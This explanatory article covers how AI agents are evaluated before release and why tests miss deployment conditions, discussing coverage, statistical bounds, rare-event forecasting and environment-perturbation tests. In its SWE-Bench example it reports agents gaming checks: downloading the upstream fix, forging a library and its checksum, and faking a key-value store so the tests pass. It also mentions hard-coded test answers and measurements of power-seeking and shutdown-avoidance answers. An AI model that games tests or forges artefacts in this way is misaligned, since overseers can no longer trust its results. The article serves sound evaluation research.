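# Pre-deployment evaluation of AI agents and its coverage of deployment conditions

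## What is tested before release, and what an agent meets afterwards

Pre-deployment evaluation of an AI agent is the testing that its developer, or an outside body working with the developer, does to inform the decision to release it. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to act on an environment, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages, and using the results to decide what to do next. Testers run an agent in a limited number of environments, many of them built for testing. Customers then run it in far more, with their own files, instructions and access rights, all of which strongly affect what it does. A good test result is therefore evidence about later use only to the extent that the tests resembled that use.

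### The parts of a test

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that lets it act. It gives the model tools and standing instructions, executes the commands the model writes, returns the output, keeps a memory of the work so far, and limits time and access. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents based on their source code, distinguishes between the set of tools, the strategy of the loop between model and tools, and compaction. Compaction is how the scaffold shortens its record of the work when the record grows too long for the model to read. Scaffolds vary considerably, and two products that contain the same model can differ in all three respects.

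The vocabulary of testing is fairly settled. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the main terms in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A grader scores an attempt, and it may be a program, another language model or a person. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt (reasoning, actions, observations), and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. Graders can assess either, and the choice matters because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

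*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example with 642 tasks. Each task comes from a public software repository, which holds a project's source code and its history. The agent gets 50 minutes, a written description of a needed change, and a container, which is a sealed-off computer system holding the repository as it stood before the real programmers made that change. The grader then applies the agent's changes to a fresh container and runs tests that the agent never saw. The score is the percentage of tasks on which those tests pass. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, scored 99.4%, failing four tasks.

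Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks in the previous version, mostly because the grade might not reflect whether the solution was correct. Unfair grading makes a result unreliable even when the environment is realistic.

### One coding agent in two places

Suppose a company reads that 99.4% figure and uses the agent to fix bugs in its own repositories. The model is the same, and perhaps the scaffold is too, but nearly everything else can change. The deployment context is everything an agent encounters in real use that can affect its behaviour. The table lists its parts for this agent, with invented but ordinary examples in the right-hand column.

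| Part of the context | In the benchmark | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A full written specification | A two-line bug report, plus house rules in a file |
| Tools | A command line, sometimes with search and edit tools | The same, plus deployment scripts and a ticket system |
| Data | Public code from 11 projects | Private code, with some customer records among the test files |
| Users | Nobody to consult | A developer who changes her mind halfway |
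| Permissions | A sealed container with no open internet | Internet access and a password for the live database |
| Other agents | None on the same code | A second agent that reviews or edits the same files |
| State left by earlier work | A fresh copy every time | A half-finished branch and notes from last week |

Each row can change what the agent does while the others stay fixed. For two of them the benchmark itself supplies evidence.

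Take instructions first. One task asked for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected the answer "Sample", but the instruction never mentioned removing the ".app" ending from the folder name. Agents reported "Sample.app", or an error, and every configuration failed. Dan and colleagues then stated the missing rule in the instruction and left the test alone, and all five systems they compared solved the task. A company's bug reports will leave out far more than that. (In the company, of course, no hidden test reveals that the agent guessed wrong.)

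Network access also affected how agents behaved. With the internet open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the repository it was supposed to be repairing, where the finished fix might be found. When Dan and colleagues closed the network, some agents, including Opus 5, could no longer download a library their code depended on and fabricated a version of it, along with the checksum entry used to verify it. The forgeries passed when the grader ran in the agent's own container and failed in a clean one. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a tester who had run only the open-network condition would have had no chance to see the forgeries, and closing the network is a precaution a careful company would take.

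### Coverage, and three ways it fails

Coverage is the share of deployment contexts about which the tests give evidence, where each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs and how much harm a failure there would do. If *p* is the frequency of a context and *h* the harm from a failure in it, then:

coverage = (sum of *p* × *h* over the contexts the tests inform) ÷ (sum of *p* × *h* over all contexts)

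The weighting can change the coverage figure a great deal. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 jobs, a failure would waste one hour of somebody's time, and that in the remaining job the agent holds the live database password and a failure would waste a thousand hours. Tests that are informative only about the 99 cover 99% of the jobs but 9% of the weighted total (99 out of 1,099). Nobody has the numbers to do this calculation for a real agent, but the definition is still useful because it separates three problems that need different remedies.

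Testing may miss a situation simply because there are too few tests, even though the test environment could produce it and would with enough runs. If one repository in ten thousand contains a clean-up script that also deletes backups, a suite of 642 tasks will probably include no such repository. An agent could then pass every task and still delete backups by running such a script after release. More runs make these gaps less likely but cost more.

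Repeating a test does not show how an agent behaves in situations the test leaves out. SWE-Bench Pro V2 contains no live database and no colleague's half-finished branch, so no number of runs will show how the agent treats either one. A situation gets tested only if someone thinks of it and builds it into a test.

Tests can also include a deployment condition but imitate it poorly, in a way that changes behaviour. This is a problem of fidelity, meaning how closely a test environment behaves like the real one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. The agent delivered a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. But the test data followed a predictable pattern, and the agent's program regenerated the values on demand instead of storing them. Although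 the tests included storing and retrieving data, they gave almost no evidence about whether the program could do it. An agent may also recognise an imitation as a test and behave differently for that reason, which makes low fidelity worse than random noise.

Krentsel and colleagues write about the programs that agents produce, but their analysis also applies fairly well to the agents themselves. They distinguish cases that an evaluator misses within its own model of the environment from conditions that the model "omits or misrepresents". A tester can in principle eliminate the first kind, but they argue that nobody can generally certify that the second kind has been eliminated in an open and changing world. This seems right, and change deserves as much attention as openness. In their example, a program runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. Coverage can thus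 fall after release even if the agent doesn't change. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the mix of situations tested and the mix met in use. It includes changes in proportion as well as new kinds of situation. For example, a benchmark in Python, Go and JavaScript is of little use to a company whose code is mostly Java.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

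Some test results are more likely than others to hold after release. A capability is something a system is able to do, such as the coding agent writing a working forgery of a software library. A propensity is how often a system does something in given conditions, such as how often the agent forges the library when a download fails and the developer wants the bug closed.

Propensity depends more on context than capability does because it is a rate, measured over a particular set of runs. One success under favourable conditions is enough to establish a capability, and that success remains informative wherever the agent is used next. Opus 5 contacted code hosts in 5.0% of runs, but only on these tasks, in this scaffold, with the network open. The figure may change with a different mix of tasks even if the model stays the same, and a better test would not find a rate that is independent of context.

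*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, to shift a model from −3 to +3 as part of placing it on a propensity scale. If a few sentences can change a propensity this way, then a measurement of it means little without the system prompt that was used. Propensities also matter beyond safety, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of task performance improve when they take propensities into account alongside capabilities.

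The contrast between capability and propensity is one of degree. A poorly designed scaffold can hide a capability, so failing to observe one is weak evidence that the agent lacks it. But most of what a company would worry about in its coding agent is propensity, such as whether it touches files outside the task, stops to ask, or admits that a fix failed. There is little doubt that the agent is able to do these things.

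### The agent in its environment as the unit of testing

If behaviour depends this much on context, the model may be the wrong thing to test. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that the relevant unit is now the "agent-in-environment" rather than the model.

They begin from the fact that agents can behave differently and earn the same score. Suppose two agents are asked to fix a bug, and one hard-codes the expected answers for the failing cases while the other repairs the underlying fault. Both pass every test supplied. In their terms, a metric fails to identify a property when two agents can score equally on the metric but differ in the property, so passing the tests here fails to identify robustness. This alone shows only that testers should look at trajectories and code as well as scores. Their further claim is that "behavior isn't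 cleanly separable from its context", so to learn why an agent acted as it did, testers have to vary its environment deliberately and see which actions change.

Developers already release the same model as more than one system. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to vetted users. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) criticizes leaderboards for crediting the model alone with results that depend on the model, scaffold and environment together.

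Estimates of the effect of the scaffold alone vary, and the more careful ones are smaller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 percentage points for Grok 4 on an older bug-fixing benchmark after a change of scaffold, but notes that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared pass rates task by task with the model held fixed and found differences of 0 to 8 points, only the largest of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. Some of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, because models that solve about 96% of the tasks have little room to differ. Across all those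 runs, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%.

That is less of a problem for the agent-in-environment view than it looks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation, and a task is part of the environment, since it consists of a repository and an instruction. Success is also a coarse measure of behaviour. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task in one scaffold as in another, and Vats and Golev found differences of up to fortyfold. Pass rates on well-specified coding tasks therefore seem fairly stable across scaffolds, but we can't assume that everything else an agent does is equally stable.

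A more practical objection is that nobody can test every environment, and a developer deciding on a release has only the model and some guesses about its customers. Cherep and colleagues do not propose abolishing ordinary benchmarks, which they consider effective when the metric identifies the property of interest. Part of the work presumably falls to the customer, since the company in the example knows about its database password and the developer does not. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that companies deploying a model may need different tests from those its developer runs.

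### The evaluation gap

The most widely endorsed statement of the problem comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. What they call the evaluation gap is that a system's results in tests before release are no dependable guide to how useful, or how dangerous, it will turn out to be in practice. (Krentsel and colleagues use the same phrase much more narrowly, for an evaluator that misses violations within its own model of the environment. From here on it has the broader meaning.)

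Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why tests before release can mislead. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure. Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, but scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Third, the possible uses are so diverse that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, and they can also miss dangerous abilities.

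The Report's evidence for this gap is limited. It summarises research published before December 2025, on systems much weaker than today's, and its examples of the gap come more from conversation and medical advice than from agents at work, although it finds that evaluations of agents face similar limitations. It shows that the gap exists but does not measure its size for any particular agent. Developers now acknowledge much the same gap in their own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's testing, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

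## What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a tester runs an agent 3,000 times and sees no failure. The failure rate is probably low, but it need not be zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit for it. Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the tester looks for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

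(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts the bound at 1% after 300 clean runs and at 0.1% after 3,000. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 3,000 runs would come out clean. A clean test doesn't by itself make it 95% likely that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

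The rule applies only when runs are independent draws from the use in question, and agent tests often don't meet this condition. If a test repeats 30 tasks 100 times each, the 3,000 runs are good evidence about those 30 tasks, but they are a sample of only 30 tasks. The bound on the share of tasks the agent fails is therefore about 10%.

Repeating a test is a poor substitute for varying it because failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. It counted a failure only when the majority of several attempts was wrong. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, the fraction 2/7 was present in about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A tester could have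 repeated the same problem thousands of times with a different fraction and learned almost nothing about this weakness.

### Testing for very high reliability

Detecting rare failures requires very large tests, even with ideal sampling. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a test of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%, so the developer would see a clean record about nine times out of ten. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce the failure about once a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it before deployment, the developer would have to test about 30 million conversations.

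The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A record with no deaths is the case that requires the fewest miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. If the software changed substantially during testing, it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

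More than twenty years before, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had reached a similar conclusion about software in general. One requirement they discussed was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Suppose an observer starts from a particular mathematical version of complete ignorance and watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is then

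*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

With no other evidence, a system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. A clean test of 1 million conversations therefore gives a 50% chance that the next million will be clean, but only a 1 in 11 chance that the next 10 million will be. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

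Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a developer's track record could supply the missing evidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, an observer who initially knew nothing about its success rate should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten safe releases, the eleventh has a 92% chance of being safe, but only if it resembles the others, which is doubtful for a more capable model with new tools.

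Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical ceiling. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the earlier paper, they point out that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. More of the doubt then concerns the test equipment and the method for deciding whether a result is correct, which for an agent is the grader. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. A clean record sets no bound on a kind of failure that the grader never detects.

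The main reply to these large numbers is that nobody starts testing a vehicle in complete ignorance of its safety. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list thread, argues that any company developing a vehicle would take many precautions, which justify some confidence in it before it drives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, turn this argument into a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates, and when few or no failures have been observed, an invented distribution would largely determine the result. Their method therefore requires only a degree of confidence that the rate already meets some engineering target, and a lower limit that no vehicle's failure rate could beat (tyres burst, for example). Of all the distributions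 that fit those two statements, they use the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than the average human driver. By their formula, about 69 million miles without a death are then enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, though the comparison is rough because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. Most of the 95% comes from the assessor's confidence before the test. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, so there is no longer a saving.

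This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini more than it contradicts them. They noted that anyone who wants a median of a million hours between failures, but will test for only a thousand, must practically begin by believing that the system achieves that figure. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A scaffold that makes it impossible to write to the live database could support a similar belief about an agent. It is hard to think of a comparable basis for confidence in the model's own choices.

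Testers can also reduce the number of runs they need through importance sampling, which means testing more often where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate. Kim and colleagues begin with a batch of ordinary tests, note which input values appear in the failures, draw those values more often in the next batch, and repeat. To estimate the failure rate, they weight each failure by how often its input occurs naturally relative to how often they drew it, so a failure on an input drawn ten times too often counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary testing for the same precision. It also distinguished two models that both scored above 99.9% on one problem, estimating their failure rates at 0.025% and 0.061%.

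Importance sampling has limits that matter especially for a clean record. The procedure learns from failures, so it can't learn from a batch without any, and Kim and colleagues left out the pairs of model and problem that had too few. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a worse problem. If the altered sampling rarely visits some region where real failures occur, the estimate can become wildly variable or collapse, even when the tester finds many failures elsewhere. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid learning a separate sampling distribution. They sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the failure. All these techniques reduce the effort needed to measure failures over a range of inputs that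 the tester has already specified.

### Contexts outside the sample

Return to the 3,000 clean runs and their bound of 0.1%. That bound holds for the contexts from which the tester drew the runs. Suppose 1% of real use takes place in other contexts. The record places no limit on failures there, so in the worst case the agent always fails in them, and

overall bound = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

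Almost all of this comes from the missing 1%, and more tests of the old kind do not touch it.

| Tests, all clean | Share of use in untested contexts | Bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 3,000, plus 300 in the missing contexts | None | 0.13% |

The 300 extra tests in the last row achieve far more than the 27,000 in the row above. (The last row uses 3.7 in place of 3, so that the bounds for the two groups hold together with 95% confidence.)

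Assuming total failure is pessimistic, because an agent that has handled 3,000 varied jobs will probably manage some jobs of a new kind. A tester with reason to believe that the agent fails at most 10% of the new jobs can use that figure instead of 100% and arrive at 0.2%. But the evidence for the 10% would have to come from somewhere other than the 3,000 runs. Weighting failures by harm can also make the result much worse. In the earlier example of the live database password, the untested 1% of jobs carried 91% of the potential harm, so a clean record on the remaining jobs would bound very little of the harm the company cares about.

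The extra 300 tests are an example of stratified sampling, in which a tester divides use into groups, tests each at random, and weights each result by the group's share of use. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, includes methods that form the groups from a risk score and then estimate the failure rate in operation. Stratification can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, because the tester doesn't have to wait for a rare but important group to turn up by chance. However, the tester must know that the group exists and roughly how large it is. Without that knowledge, the alternative is to reduce the untested share of use by forbidding use outside tested conditions, as operating limits do for self-driving cars.

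### Combinations of conditions

The groups are hard to list because conditions combine. The earlier table divides a deployment context into seven parts, and the scaffold makes an eighth. If each came in five varieties, which is a very crude assumption, there would be 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. A large developer might be able to run that many short tests, but building the environments would be harder, and a ninth factor with five varieties would multiply the number by five.

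When there are too many combinations of conditions to test, software engineers usually turn to combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few factors at a time. Testers use a covering array, a table in which each row is one test and each column gives the value of one factor. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) gives a small example with four factors that have three values each. There are 81 possible combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of values from every two factors.

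With eight factors of five values each, any two factors have 25 possible pairs of values, and each test can include only one of those pairs. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 25 tests, a minimum that *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gives for a smaller design with two five-valued factors. The true minimum for eight factors is slightly higher, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six five-valued factors. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests. Both numbers are far smaller than the 390,625 tests needed to cover every combination of all eight factors.

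Smaller test suites are useful only if failures come from a few interacting factors. There is good evidence that they do in conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most failures, larger combinations caused progressively fewer, and nearly all failures involved at most six factors. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) reports that, on average, 67% of failures came from a single factor, 93% from one or two, and 98% from at most three. On this basis, *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that test suites 20 to 700 times smaller than exhaustive ones can find nearly as many faults.

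Nobody appears to have measured this distribution for language-model agents. *TestifAI* (2026) observes that earlier uses of combinatorial testing on neural networks aimed for diverse inputs and did not model how interacting conditions change behaviour. The closest evidence is mixed. The failures that Kim and colleagues found on mathematics problems fit the premise, since one value of one factor accounted for more than 80% of them in several cases.

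Wan and Wang got less comforting results when they tested four models that answer questions about images. Using 1,500 questions, they damaged the image in five ways (blur, for example) and the question in five ways (typing errors, for example), each at four strengths, and tried all 400 combinations. The two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on between 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under every kind of damage applied alone. In one case, the answer stayed correct ("black") when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question was slightly garbled, but changed to "brown" when both were.

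Arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of values found only 53–57% of these vulnerable questions. Trying the most severe damage first found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. At least here, using prior data on where models fail worked better than balanced coverage.

Part of the explanation is how factors are counted. The arrays treated the kind and strength of damage as separate factors for both the image and the question, so a failure that needs one particular blur with one particular garbling involves all four factors. If each damaged image were instead one value of a single factor, and each damaged question one value of another, every failure would involve at most two factors, but covering all pairs would take the full 400 tests. The claim that failures come from few factors has no definite meaning until someone specifies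 the list of factors, and no standard list exists for agents. For example, the calculation above treats "instructions" as one factor, but it could as easily be split into fifty.

A conventional program with a fault usually fails every time the triggering values occur together, so one run per row is enough, but an agent may fail only one time in a hundred under the same combination. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each row would take 300 clean runs per row, or 7,500 runs for the minimum of 25 rows.

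Some tools for testing agents do not measure coverage of combinations. *AgentAssay* (2026) scores coverage separately along five dimensions, including the share of supported models that the tests used, and takes the geometric mean. The mean falls to zero if any dimension is wholly untested, but a suite can score fully on models and on tools without running most pairings of the two. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) instead prompts a language model to list sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, work out how each could end badly, and turn the results into test cases. This can add contexts that a human tester overlooked, but it doesn't measure how many remain.

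### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A pass-or-fail record also omits how likely each query was to draw a harmful response. A query that drew a harmless response in testing may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures when a model receives many more queries than it did in testing. They work with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas.

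Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. What they forecast is therefore a threshold, *Q*(*n*), which one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. *Q*(100,000) is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst query in a deployment of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain nothing that extreme, so the value has to come from extrapolation:

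1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by sampling many responses or, for one exact wording, by reading its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads out values that are crowded near zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above it.
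4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/*n*, read off the score there, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight. When the line is straight, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold.

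Invented numbers show how quickly this can rise. Suppose the top 1% of test queries begins at an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. The values of −ln *Q* are then 13.8 and 9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 6.1 and 4.1, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000, the latter far higher than for any query in the test.

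The fitted line also gives the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. This chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to trigger it. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the behaviour, it will appear at least once 63% of the time.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a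 factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. The average absolute error was below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were very small.

Jones and colleagues also ran a test closer to a change of deployment context. They generated 100,000 system prompts that assigned a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. This is encouraging, but choosing an answer from a list is very different from taking an action over many steps with real tools, and they caution that such answers may not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

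The method depends on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only the change in the number of queries. Their "deployments" were held-out queries from the same generator, at most 1,000 times as many as in the test. If the test lacks a kind of query, that kind cannot affect the ten highest scores or the line, so the forecast also has the problem of the missing 1%. *SCARCE* (2026) similarly argues that scaling up by volume does not estimate the risk across a population of users in which a known fraction are attackers.

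Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. Developers can get closer to that condition with deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations to an unreleased model. Jones and colleagues concede that attackers adapt to each model and that users find new uses for models as they improve. Forecasts based on past queries are probably most trustworthy for a model that replaces a similar one in an established service.

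### Long tasks and saved progress

An agent can also try again after a failure, and it may keep its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects tests for dangerous abilities, such as setting up its own infrastructure. In these tests, failure is the safe result. Complete successes are too rare to count, so testers divide the task into ordered milestones, prepare the environment as though the agent had just reached each one, and let it attempt the next a few times. A clean sheet is a record in which every attempt failed.

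Suppose the task has *k* milestones and the agent passes each with a small probability *p* per attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it must pass all *k* in a row, and its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is approximately *B* × *p*ᵏ. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is far larger, approximately (*B* × *p*)ᵏ ÷ *k*!. With four milestones, 100 attempts and *p* of one in a thousand, the chance is roughly one in 10 billion if the agent starts over after each failure and one in 250,000 if it keeps its progress.

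The same clean record therefore supports very different limits on deployment, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take a published record in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all four milestones in a row to finish. If the milestones are equally hard, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 40 straight failures is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. The chance of passing all four in a row is then *p*⁴, or about 0.00006. (Unequal milestones with the same chance of 40 failures would make this product smaller.) Within *B* attempts, such a run can start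 in at most *B* − 3 places, so the chance of finishing is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10.

When checkpoints save progress at only some milestones, the number of failed test attempts a tester must collect falls between the number needed when every failure erases all progress and the number needed when no progress is lost. The paper proves a bound for any arrangement of checkpoints by counting the places where the necessary unbroken runs could occur. For four milestones and a small target risk, the required number of failed attempts grows as the fourth root of *B* with no checkpoints, as the square root of *B* with one checkpoint halfway, and in proportion to *B* with a checkpoint after every milestone. To certify a risk of at most one in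 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 failed attempts if every failure erases all progress and about 16 million if no progress is lost.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that, for small risks, no valid test plan can do substantially better. The best plan spreads its attempts equally over the milestones in stretches the agent would still rarely complete within its budget, and makes almost no attempts on stretches it would nearly always complete.

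In ordinary use, an agent's saved files, notes and credentials act much like checkpoints. So a customer who gives the agent persistent memory can weaken the conclusion drawn from a test without changing the model, its skill at any single step or the test record.

The proofs hold only under strong conditions. The agent must have no other route to the goal and no way to skip a milestone. Its chance of passing the next milestone must also never be higher in deployment, whatever has happened before, than it was from the tester's prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this last condition the transport assumption and state that the test does not check it.

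The assumption that milestone success rates can be multiplied fails when several successes share a cause. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both if somebody has left an administrator's password in the files and neither if not. If this happens in 1% of deployments, an agent tested on each milestone in fresh environments would pass each one 1% of the time. Multiplying those rates predicts that the agent will complete the task in one deployment out of 10,000, but it will complete it in one out of 100. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its failed attempts, or if the states it reaches on its own differ from the ones the tester prepared. Earlier research that the paper cites found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

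## Experiments that change the environment before the task starts

To find out whether an untested condition matters, a tester can change only that condition and run the task again. The two versions form a matched pair with the same instruction and grader, so if an agent usually passes one and usually fails the other, the change in the environment is the cause.

A task consists of an instruction *I*, an environment *E* and a grader *G*. A matched pair consists of the original task (*I*, *E*, *G*) and the same task in a changed environment, (*I*, *E*′, *G*). The agent attempts each version several times, and the result is the drop in its success rate from the first to the second.

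Choosing *E*′ is the hard part. Most changes to a computer, such as renaming a folder that the agent never opens, make no difference to a given task. Others make the task impossible, so evaluators learn nothing about the agent when it fails.

### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a pipeline called AGNI to find changes between those extremes. It starts from a run that worked and looks for something the run took for granted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 plays every part that needs a language model:

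1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops any task that it never solves.
2. It reads the attempts and lists assumptions that the instruction doesn't guarantee, such as that a folder accepts new files or that a command behaves in the usual way.
3. It proposes a change that would break one assumption, makes the change in the container, and writes a new reference solution for the changed environment.
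4. AGNI runs the old and new reference solutions. It keeps the change only if the new one passes and the old one fails.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must pass, every passing attempt must show a genuine adjustment to the change, and no attempt may cheat.

For example, a task may require the agent to write a file in a folder called /workspace. In the original environment, the agent writes the file and passes. The instruction doesn't specify that the folder is writable, so the changed version can make it read-only. The same command now returns an error. To recover, the agent has to recognize that the folder's permissions caused the error, restore write access and retry the command. An agent that only repeats the command will fail, even though it can write the file in the original environment.

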